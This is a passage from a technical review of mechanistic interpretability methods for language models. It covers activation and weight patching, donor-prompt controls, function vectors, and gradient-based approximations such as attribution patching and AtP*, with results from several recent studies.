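Patching the whole residual stream at the final colon, where the model answers, changed almost nothing up to layer 20. Patching it in layers 23 to 29 moved the pointer, and patching it from layer 30 onward moved the finished letter. The colon therefore holds a reference to a panel before it holds the panel's letter.

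The researchers traced that reference through three groups of heads. Binding heads act at the word for the shape and work out which panel the question refers to. Relay heads carry the result to the colon. (These are different from the relays in the dose experiments, which were components that reinforced a core.) Gaze heads at the colon then look at the chosen panel. Patches of separate inputs distinguish their jobs:

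| What came from the source run | Result in the target run | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of eight heads at the shape word | The source's request moves | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by eight heads at the shape word | The source's layout moves | 83.1% |
| Both of these | The pointer moves | 95.0% |
| Image values read by the binding heads | No change | 95.4% |
| Values read by 16 relay heads | The pointer moves | 87.5% |
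| Queries of 32 gaze heads | The pointer moves | 74.0% |
| Image values read by the gaze heads | The source image's letter from the target's panel | 93.7% |

Most of the eight query heads and eight key heads were also binding heads. They produce the pointer by matching a request against a layout. The relay heads come much closer to only passing information along, since their new values moved the pointer while their own queries and keys stayed the same.

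Gandikota and colleagues then tested whether the binding heads act through the relay heads. They patched the source's pointer into the binding heads and let the result reach only the relay heads of an otherwise unedited run. The answer followed the pointer in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the patch on the binding heads but restored the relay heads' original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. This is stronger evidence for a chain than a large effect from each group separately, because it shows that the effect of the binding heads passes through the relay heads.

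The relay heads read mainly from the shape word. Letting them read source values only at that word moved the pointer in 47.3% of cases, compared with 9.9% when they read source values only at the question mark. No other single token moved it in more than 0.2% of cases.

Even this well-separated circuit has a backup. When the researchers stopped the gaze heads from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter 88.2% of the time. Information about the letter had also passed from the image to the tokens between the shape word and the colon, and from there it could reach the colon. Blocking both routes reduced correct answers to 2.6%. A researcher who ran only the first knockout could have concluded that the gaze heads do little, although patching their queries changes which panel the model reads.

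### Redirecting attention

Pattern patching needs a second run that attends to the desired position. A researcher can instead write the pattern by hand, as Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They listed ten labelled words in a prompt, added a vector representing a concept to the model's internal state at one of them, and asked the model to name the altered position or answer "none". The prompt text was the same wherever they added the vector.

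The researchers looked for the heads that determine the reported position by replacing each head's final output with its output from an unaltered run and measuring the fall in accuracy. One or two heads in a single layer stood out in each model, and the researchers called them router heads. But their accuracy measure counted both "none" and a wrong position as errors, so a large fall didn't show whether a head affected the decision to answer "none" or the choice of position.

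They therefore left the vector at one position and forced the router heads to put all their attention on the token just after a different word. The value vectors stayed as they were. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models answered as follows, with the remaining answers naming other positions:

| Model | Names the redirected position | Names the altered position | Answers "none" |
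|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2% | 1.6% | 32.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 3.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.0% | 27.6% | 30.8% |

The models often named the redirected position even though nothing had changed there. The information needed to name a position must therefore already be available at that position, and the router heads select which position's information reaches the answer. The result also held when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the heads were not producing a fixed label for each place in the list. The evidence is weakest for Gemma, which named the altered position more often than the redirected one when the labels were the digits in order.

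Hand-written attention patterns can be stronger than any the model normally produces. Qwen and LLaMA output the redirected position more often than they had output the truly altered one without any intervention (54.5% and 44.3%). An ablation that makes too large a change has the same problem. An unnatural pattern could also work through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. Repeating the test with a pattern from a real run helps.

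Zou and colleagues came close to this by patching real head outputs. They also identified 32 gate heads per model, in earlier layers, that affect whether the model reports any position. They then combined gate-head outputs from a run altered at one position with router-head outputs from a run altered at another. Qwen named the router heads' position in 38.0% of trials and the gate heads' position in 2.9%, and the other two models gave similar results. When the gate heads had their unaltered outputs, Qwen answered "none" in 76.3% of trials, compared with 37.7% in ordinary altered runs, even though the router heads still received position information. The gate heads therefore mainly affect whether the model reports a position, and the router heads mainly affect which position it reports, although each group also has some influence on the other part.

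### Transplanting weights

A component's activation reflects the computation of everything upstream, while its weights do not. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to look for components that supply information. The method gives a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same prompt, and copies one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. If the base model then forms the internal state that the instruction should produce, the change to that component's weights is enough to help create the state.

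To measure this, they first found a direction for each instruction, such as writing only in capital letters. They averaged the difference in the tuned model's residual stream between prompts with the instruction and the same prompts without it. *F* is the similarity between this direction and the residual stream at a chosen layer. The score for a component *c* is

*E*(*c*) = average over prompts of [*F*(base with tuned *c*) − *F*(base)] / [*F*(tuned) − *F*(base)].

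If *F* is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the score is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Replacing the component's activation instead of its weights gives a corresponding activation score.

A small example shows how the two scores differ. Let a source compute *s* = *ax* and a messenger compute *m* = *bs*. The output is *m*, and *x* is 1. The weights *a* and *b* are both 1 in the tuned model, and any weight that tuning changed was 0 in the base model.

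| What tuning changed | Activation score, source | Activation score, messenger | Weight score, source | Weight score, messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Messenger only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When tuning changed only the source component, activation patching can't distinguish it from the routing component, but weight patching can. If the base model already produced the signal and tuning only taught it to pass the signal on, weight patching identifies the routing component instead. The method finds where training made the two models differ, which need not be where the information originates. When tuning changed both components, transplanting the weights of just one fails because the behavior depends on both changes. Denoising misses the parts of an AND circuit for the same reason.

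On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the behaviour, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which early neurons are candidate sources, middle-layer heads gather and route their signals, and later neurons carry out the instruction by turning it into words.

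They also traced backwards from the 20 heads that scored highest under activation patching to find the neurons best placed to supply their input. Weight patching had independently found 35% of those neurons on average over the six instructions in the 3B model, and 54% for the best-matching head. This supports the proposed link between sources and gatherers, though it leaves much of the heads' input unexplained.

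Part of the contrast between heads and neurons may come from the method. The researchers transplanted all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because in many models several heads share the same key and value weights. This would understate the role of any head that tuning had taught to read new content through its value weights. However, tuning changed the MLP weights more than the attention weights on average, which fits the idea that the neurons hold more of the new behaviour.

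The larger limitation of weight patching is that it needs two models with the same architecture. It can't find the sources of a behaviour when a model has no suitable partner, or when both models show the behaviour equally. It is also slow at the level of individual neurons. Scoring all of them in the 3B model took about 25 hours on three GPUs, so in practice a full search starts with a gradient approximation.

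### When a patch removes the problem

Using a clean activation can also mislead, because it can remove the problem that a later component has to solve. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models several worked examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and asked them to infer what "?" meant and apply it to new numbers. One example used a different operation from the rest. This bad example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across this task and a similar one with invented words.

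The researchers proposed that heads in early and middle layers take in the conflicting evidence and heads in late layers resolve the conflict. Searching for the resolving heads by patching in activations from a run with only good examples can produce false positives. Patching an early head removes the bad evidence, so the late heads no longer have a conflict to resolve and the answer recovers, even though the early head did not resolve the conflict.

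Jiao and colleagues say this is why they did not use patching. They did not run the patching experiment, so they have no estimate of how often the error would occur, but the error follows directly from the chain. Instead of patching, they measured how much each head's direct support for the right operation over the wrong one fell when they introduced the bad example.

That measure keeps the conflict in place, but a late head may support the wrong operation only because it accurately passes on what earlier heads wrote. Something like this seems to happen in Qwen3-4B, where ablating the early heads reduced the late heads' shift towards the wrong operation. Ablating the late heads improved accuracy by up to 10% in the smallest model, relative to its accuracy with the bad example, but by no more than 2% in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence that resolution fails at these heads is therefore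 fairly weak in the larger models.

One check for the false positive is to patch the early head while holding the late heads at their outputs from the conflicted run. If the recovery disappears, the early head was acting by changing the late heads' inputs. Another check is to use two runs that both contain a conflict but resolve it in opposite ways. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) swaps activations between runs in which a vision-language model answers from the image (a blue strawberry) and runs in which it answers from what it knows (strawberries are red). When both runs contain the conflict, a patch can't succeed merely by removing it.

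Researchers don't always have such a pair. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies models trained on contradictory biographies of the same people, so no prompt is free of the contradiction. It therefore takes clean activations from a second model, trained on one consistent biography per person. Those activations don't contain the conflict, so the same false positive is possible.

### Routing as computation

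These tests separate choosing and moving information from producing it. One objection is that choosing is often the whole computation. In the graph task, every possible answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to work out where to look. The same is largely true of the IOI task.

Wu and colleagues provide evidence for this view by running the same layers twice from the same internal state, once with a learned adjustment for taking one step along the graph and once with an adjustment for taking two. Moving attention patterns from the two-step run into the one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse patch raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. In both cases, the values still came from the run that received the patch. Changing where the heads attended was usually enough to change whether the model took one step or two, so these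 heads helped determine the computation as well as passing information along.

Whether a component counts as a source also depends on which information one follows and how finely one divides the model. The binding heads supply the pointer to a panel, but they only help to route the letter inside it. Duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit supply the signal that a name has occurred before, but they read the names from earlier in the stream. If the unit of analysis is a whole layer, one component can contain both a neuron that produces a signal and a head that moves it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results and call the neurons they found sources only at the level of single heads and neurons.

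The distinction is still useful if a claim names the information and the size of the components. An experiment can test "these heads supply the pointer", but "these heads are the source of the behaviour" is too vague. Gandikota and colleagues' results suggest a workable way to distinguish supplying from routing. At the shape word, patching the queries moved only the request, and patching the keys moved only the layout. The pointer moved only when both changed, so neither input had contained it and the heads must have produced it. For the relay heads, changing the values was enough to move the pointer, so it existed before those heads read it.

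This criterion requires prompts in which each candidate piece of information leads to a different answer. Such prompts are easy to construct with letters in panels, but harder in the earlier refusal example, where different mechanisms lead to the same words. Separating those mechanisms requires transfers between prompts with matched controls.

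## Varying the prompt context to test what a component carries

Suppose one attention head stores the link between France and Paris, and another copies whichever city a story mentions. In a story about France set in Paris, both write "Paris". If the story is set in Lyon instead, the first head still writes "Paris" and the second writes "Lyon". Changing the context therefore distinguishes a supplying component, which contributes the same content each time, from a routing component, whose output depends on what its source holds.

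Comparing a head's outputs in the two stories would reveal this difference, but not whether later layers use what the head writes. Patching the head's activation from one prompt (the donor) into another (the target) tests this. The activation could carry the operation requested in the donor, the donor's words or numbers, its answer, or something about its format. Distinguishing these possibilities requires several donors, each sharing some features with the target and differing in others.

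### Building a set of donors

Take the target "What is 8 − 2?" and the claim that a head carries the requested operation. The table shows what the model should answer if the patch moves one kind of content perfectly:

| Donor prompt | Patch moves the operation | Patch moves the numbers | Patch moves the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 8 + 2? | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| What is 5 × 2? | 16 | 3 | 10 |
| What is 9 − 4? | 6 | 5 | 5 |
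| What is 5 + 4? | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Find the sum of 5 and 4. | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Using "8 + 2" as the donor can't show whether the head carries the operation or the answer, since both predict 10. A same-answer control, "5 × 2", also equals 10 but uses a different operation, so if it makes the model say 10 too, the head is carrying the answer. "9 − 4" is a same-computation control. Moving subtraction into a subtraction prompt should change nothing, so any large effect must come from something in the donor other than the operation.

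"5 + 4" is a shuffled donor, which keeps the operation but replaces the specific content. The last donor changes the wording too. If the "5 + 4" donor produces 10 and the reworded one doesn't, the head may carry the operation in a form that depends on the question's wording.

Two further controls check the procedure. Patching in the target's own activation should have no effect, and patching in a random vector of the same length measures how much an arbitrary disturbance of that size changes the answer.

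In the earlier refusal example, the donors would include toxic and harmless requests, each with and without a mention of a particular demographic group. If donors that mention the group make the model refuse a harmless target whether or not those donors are toxic, the head is not carrying only a judgement of toxicity.

### A condition that disagrees with the answer

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, built a small set of this kind. Their target prompt gave a rule, "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a number. They wanted to know where the model holds the condition (whether the number is greater than 5) and where it holds the answer word. Swapping "dog" and "cat" in the rule makes the two disagree. For a target number of 7, whose answer is "dog", the donors make these predictions:

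| Donor | Donor's condition | Donor's answer | Patch moves the condition | Patch moves the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | False | dog | cat | dog |

They patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, patches in layers 20 to 22 followed the condition. The swapped rule never changed the answer when its condition was true, and it changed the answer 97% to 100% of the time when its condition was false. At layer 23, the figures were 99% and 0%, so patches there followed the answer word.

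The test covered three models in six languages. Seventeen of the 18 model-language pairs met a criterion that Thavarasa and Sukumar set in advance, and the other narrowly missed it.

This locates the condition at a layer and position, but does not identify the component that computed it. It also leaves open the possibility that the patch moves the number and later layers evaluate it again. A donor with a different threshold would settle this. With the rule "greater than 3" and the number 4, the donor's condition is true, but 4 fails the target's test. Thavarasa and Sukumar did not run this version, but they have indirect evidence against re-evaluation, because patching the number's position has no effect by layer 20.

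They then looked for a direction that turns the condition into an answer word. In every model, a learned direction switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly on new prompts, but it switched "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the direction still worked for "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese. Testing only "dog" and "cat" would have made the direction look like a general mechanism for choosing between answers.

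### Function vectors

The best-known activations that transfer between contexts are function vectors, from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They come from prompts that teach a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". The procedure, which *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) restates and extends to written instructions, has four steps:

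1. Average each head's output over many prompts for the same task.
2. Insert that average into prompts whose examples have shuffled answers, and measure how much it helps the model give the right one.
3. Add together the averages of the few heads that help most.
4. Add the resulting vector to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt.

The model then performs the task, even when the new prompt contains no examples or is ordinary text. Averaging controls for the donor's content because details that vary between the prompts largely cancel out, but anything the prompts all share remains, including their format.

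In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that much of a function vector reflects the format of the question. They presented seven relations, such as antonyms and singular–plural pairs, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but vectors for the same relation from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal.

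They added antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed English antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". The vector from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions mainly promoted the beginnings of French words, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The heads were therefore moving a mixture of the antonym relation and how it was presented in the source prompts.

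Opiełka and colleagues also chose heads whose outputs were most similar across formats for the same relation. Vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, but when the formats matched, they generally steered less strongly than function vectors. In each model, the two methods' top five heads did not overlap, which suggests that the heads that most affect the answer are largely different from those that represent the relation most consistently.

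However, two vectors with low similarity may still transfer, so transfer has to be tested directly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors across many prompt templates and found that their cosine similarity barely predicted how well they transferred (correlations of at most 0.20 in absolute value).

### Shuffled donors

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) used shuffled donors to separate a rule from the tokens that illustrate it. Each example had three arbitrary tokens, with the last repeating the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Earlier work had identified induction heads that infer the pattern and retrieval heads that fetch the token to repeat.

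Wessel moved the induction heads' activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. Matched donor prompts shared tokens with the target prompt. Shuffled donor prompts used the same rule with entirely different tokens, so their activations couldn't simply supply the answer. For the ABA rule in Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds of donor raised accuracy to 83%. The shuffled donors had 69% of the matched donors' effect in Gemma-2-2B and 52% in Qwen3-4B. The Llama heads seem to carry the rule itself, while the other models' heads also carry something tied to the tokens.

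Wessel also gave Gemma a prompt with two tokens and no examples. Patching the induction and retrieval heads from an ABA donor raised the rate of repeating the first token from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads had almost no effect. Patching from an ABB donor raised the rate of repeating the second token from 8% to 73%. Adding a function vector for ABA instead of patching produced a first-token rate of 86%, but only 13% with the retrieval heads disabled. The vector supplies the rule, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to find the right token.

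*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a similar control for written reasoning. It patches activations from the model's reasoning on one question into a run on another. If the patch still moves the output closer to what the model gives when it reasons, the activations carry more than the first question's numbers and names.

### A stress test for claimed roles

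Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether heads that pass the usual tests for a role also pass a transfer test with matched controls. The study separates four kinds of evidence:

- **Necessity:** setting the head's output to zero damages one type of task more than others.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task or operation the prompt requires.
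- **Ablation reversal:** restoring the head's clean output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation changes the answer to match the donor's computation, and does so more than the controls.

The tests used three instruction-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They covered five types of task on each model, which were arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, including every model and every task type.

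Qwen's clock-time questions were a promising case. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875, leaving it with about 15% of its original probability. The same ablation lowered the right answer's log-probability by at most 0.486 on any other type of task. The leading head, L0H0, also passed the reversal test. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens, so the head contributes while the model processes the question.

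Quirke then moved L0H0's activation from questions that add time into matched questions that subtract it. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable. The rise was larger, 1.338, when the donor asked for the same computation as the target, so the first rise alone doesn't show that the patch transferred addition. Scores also rose for other candidates related to the operation, and even for impossible or wrongly formatted answers. Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad context from the donor prompt.

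The head's position supports that reading. L0H0 is in the first layer, so it can read only the prompt's tokens, not the output of earlier layers. It could carry the word "after" or "before", but it could hardly carry an operation that the model has already computed. Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these transfers, so the control's effect may not really be larger, but the argument requires only that the two effects are comparable.

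The other heads that passed the reversal test also failed to transfer cleanly:

| Model and task | Head | Repair at the prompt | Change in the donor answer's log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rises by 1.338 |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
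| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control moves as much |

In Mistral's comparison task, patching the top five heads from a donor prompt with the opposite comparison reduced the share of prompts for which the model ranked the right answer first from 0.730 to 0.645. The same-answer control reduced it even more, from 0.725 to 0.600, so the patches disrupted the model whether or not they introduced the intended change in computation.

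Decodability was the least informative of the four tests. A classifier could identify the type of task from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy, but it did at least as well with random heads from the same layers.

### Two readings of a failed transfer

A failed transfer can mean that the head carries no reusable operation, or that the experiment can't detect the one it carries. To distinguish between these, Quirke tried the method on states already known to transfer. A function vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt did not specify which comparison to make. When the prompt contained an explicit instruction to make the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero. The head transfers were all tested against conflicting explicit instructions, so the successful control does not show that the method could have worked for them.

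For the harder case, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact state for the chosen operation. Changing that state raised the success rate from 0.04 to 0.94, while the strongest random control reached 0.33. This shows that such an override is possible in principle, but only one toy model showed it, and the state was in the residual stream rather than a head's output. Quirke accepts that the failures in the larger models don't prove that the heads lack a portable state.

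In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) give an example of attention heads in a real model overriding an explicit request. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompts that each contained a list and asked for the item of some category. The donor prompt might ask for a fruit, for example, and the target prompt, with a different list, for a vehicle. They copied only the queries of 79 heads at the last two tokens from the donor prompt into the target prompt. In 86.3% of trials, the model's top choice from the target's list was then the item in the donor's category, which in this example is the fruit.

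The donor's answer, the target's answer and the expected answer after patching were always different, so the patch could not have worked by transferring the answer word. It still worked 80% of the time when the donor's list contained no fruit. The queries therefore carry the request, and the keys from the list supply information about each item. When Sharma and colleagues also swapped the fruit's keys with those of an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of trials.

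This experiment differs from Quirke's in two ways that could explain the different results. Quirke moved the activations of at most five heads, while Sharma and colleagues found that patching one head often had too little effect because other heads counteracted the change. Sharma and colleagues also moved only queries, whereas moving a head's output would also transfer the item it had read in the donor's list. A fairer test of whether a head carries a request might move the queries of a larger group of heads.

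Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, moved the whole residual stream at the last token from a donor prompt to a target prompt. They built ORION, a collection of 15 datasets in which any request can apply to any context from the same task. For example, the donor might ask for the city in its story, while the target asks for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. The model outputs "Bob" if the transfer has no effect, the donor's city if it carries over the answer, and "Paris" if it carries over the request.

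In Pythia-2.8B, patching before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, patching around layers 15 and 16 moved the request, and patching after layer 27 moved the finished answer. Patching moved the request strongly in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, in models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. It also moved the request when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other.

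As a further control, Variengien and Winsor wrote the donor's question directly into the target's prompt. The direct effects and attention patterns of later components in this unpatched run differed by less than 12% from those in the patched run. This similarity makes it less likely that the patch worked through a dormant pathway.

A transfer can also fail because it moves only one of two matching pieces. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks. In Llama-3-70B, the final token first holds a pointer to the right drink and later the drink itself. The donor story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. Patching layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the other drink in the target story, and patching after layer 56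 changed it to "tea", the donor's answer.

To follow a pointer, the model matches it with an address stored beside the information it needs. Some of the test stories stated whether one character could see the other. Between layers 24 and 31, this information transferred only when both that statement and the question and answer were patched. Patching either part alone left a new pointer with an old address, or the reverse, so the two did not match. An experimenter who tried only one of these patches would have wrongly concluded that the information was absent.

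### Has anyone run a complete test?

A complete test of one component's role would vary the computation, the answer and the surface form separately. It would also include random controls, a positive control under the same conditions, and criteria fixed before the final measurements. None of these studies does all of this for a single component.

Thavarasa and Sukumar come closest, having fixed their thresholds in advance, separated the condition from the answer, and varied the language and answer words. But their main result concerns a position in the residual stream, and their search for a general answer-choosing direction had no positive control. Quirke tested individual heads with a fuller set of controls, but without a positive control that matched the failed transfers. Sharma and colleagues showed that a defined set of heads carries requests across formats and languages. Ablating those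 heads reduced accuracy to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when random heads were ablated, but they did not set a criterion for success in advance.

In *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose where to patch using one set of examples, then evaluated that choice once on another set, which guards against searching until something works. In GPT-2, moving a state at one early position let the model select between adding, subtracting and copying with 79.9% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the donor and 33.3% by chance. Making the same change at other positions or in late layers gave much lower accuracy.

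In a simpler version with only addition and subtraction, a new vector trained at another position eventually matched the transfer. Training can create a signal where the model had none, so the trained vector's success is weak evidence of where the model originally stored the information. Moving an existing state without training avoids this problem. However, Lu and colleagues could not establish in Qwen that the effect of the transferred values depended on which donor they came from.

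### When a new context changes the mechanism

Varying the context assumes that the model solves the task the same way each time, which isn't always true of tasks that use filter heads. When the question comes before the list, moving these heads' queries into another prompt has almost no effect. With this order, the model can check each item as it reads it and store a mark on the ones that match. When Sharma and colleagues moved this mark to a different item, the model chose that item. The heads still encoded some of the request, since queries from question-first prompts worked in 39.8% of trials when moved into question-last prompts. A researcher who tested only question-first prompts could have missed a role that the heads perform reliably in other prompts.

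Models often seem to use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on different variants of the same task. A circuit from one variant explained the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs it tested. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between circuits for different templates, and concludes that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task.

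Different circuits need not mean different roles, though. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared IOI prompts in which the correct name came first with those in which it came second. Head L9H9 was a name mover in both, but the signals at the position it attends from pointed in partly opposite directions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* objects that this comparison changed the structure of the task and did not test whether the circuits were interchangeable. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), an average of 73% of the heads for a task were the same whether the prompt gave examples or instructions, and these shared heads produced the same outputs in both cases.

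A component can also have a role that holds only in some contexts. Variengien and Winsor found heads in Pythia-2.8B that retrieved the city from a story only for particular cities, such as Cusco, even though the transfer of requests worked for cities in general. Such a head would fail a test on stories set in Paris, but "retrieves the city when it is Cusco" would still be an accurate description. When a role fails to transfer, researchers should try narrowing the claim to the contexts where the evidence holds before discarding it. Ablating the component in the new context can help explain the failure. If the ablation has no effect, the model may be using another mechanism, or a backup may be compensating for the loss.

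Each additional control requires more patched runs. Testing ten heads on 100 targets takes 1,000 runs with one donor per target and 5,000 with five, and repeating the tests with known backups removed doubles the number. The computation is still manageable for models of this size. Quirke's transfer tests took one to two hours per combination of model and task on one A100 GPU, and the whole study took about 60 to 80 hours. Writing the prompts is often harder, because the model must answer the target and every donor correctly, and few behaviours divide as neatly as arithmetic.

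Which controls to run next depends on the result of the first transfer. If the donor changes the answer, the same-answer, same-computation and random controls are needed to find out what was transferred. If the answer stays the same, there is little for those controls to explain, and it is more useful to run a positive control that has to overcome the same kind of explicit request.

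## Errors from fast approximations and from patching directions

Testing every component by patching takes one run per component for each pair of prompts. That is manageable for 144 attention heads but not for individual neurons. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

Two shortcuts make larger searches practical. One estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient instead of running the patch, but this can miss important components. The other uses optimisation to find a single direction inside an activation that changes the output when patched, but it can find a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

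### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2022, assumes that the output changes in a straight line as an activation moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. Write *a* and *a*′ for a component's activations on the two prompts and *Y* for the output score. The estimated effect of noising the component is

(*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*Y*/∂*a*,

where the gradient comes from the clean run. A single backward pass computes this gradient for every component, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass give estimates for the whole model.

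The estimate fails when the slope at the clean activation poorly predicts the effect of moving further away. This often happens with attention weights, because they flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and one other position, and adds three times its weight on "Mary" to the logit difference. If *s* is how much higher "Mary" scores than the other position, that weight is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

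On the clean prompt, *s* is 10 and the weight is 0.99995. Patching in a corrupted key lowers *s* to −2 and the weight to 0.12, so the logit difference falls by 2.64. But the slope of the weight at *s* = 10 is only 0.000045, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 3 × 12 × 0.000045, or 0.0016. A search that relied on this estimate would discard the key.

Kramár and colleagues found that many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low in Pythia-12B were queries and keys whose patches changed attention a lot. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. In the example, this gives the true fall of 2.64. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

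### Effects that cancel

A component's total effect is the sum of its direct effect on the output and its indirect effects through later components. If these are similar in size and opposite in sign, a small error in estimating one of them can make the total appear to be zero.

Self-repair creates this pattern because later components offset part of the loss. In the figures given earlier, ablating head L9H9 removed a direct contribution of 2.99 and later changes restored 2.36, leaving a fall of 0.63. If a gradient overestimated the repair by a quarter, it would put the repair at 2.95 and the total fall at 0.04. Exact patching already understates L9H9's contribution, and the approximation could make it appear close to zero.

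Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. Suppose that all of L9H9's repair passed through one later layer. The estimate would be 2.99 with that layer blocked, 0 with L9H9's own layer blocked, and 0.04 with any of the other ten blocked. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, which gives 3.39/11 = 0.31. This is half the true effect but about eight times the uncorrected estimate. AtP\* is attribution patching with both GradDrop and the attention correction.

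Some evidence suggests that cancellation caused the errors in Pythia-12B. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect effects. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, which makes GradDrop less useful when researchers average over many prompts.

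### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the remaining error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the component's own activation function. In three model families, the curvature of the final output differed from that of the neuron's activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

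Their method adds a second-order term to the estimate:

*δ* · ∂*Y*/∂*a* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*,

where *δ* is *a*′ − *a* and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The interaction term described earlier also depends on second derivatives, but it combines the component's change with the change in everything around it. Here the component's change appears twice. One extra backward pass gives *Hδ* without building the whole matrix, and the calculation takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path from *a* to *a*′ into steps and correct the estimate at each one.

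The attention example shows why the steps can matter:

| Method | Estimated fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | 2.64 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0016 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.011 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 3.04 |
| Recomputing the attention weights | 2.64 |

At *s* = 10 the curve is so flat that its second derivative is tiny too, so a single correction barely helps.

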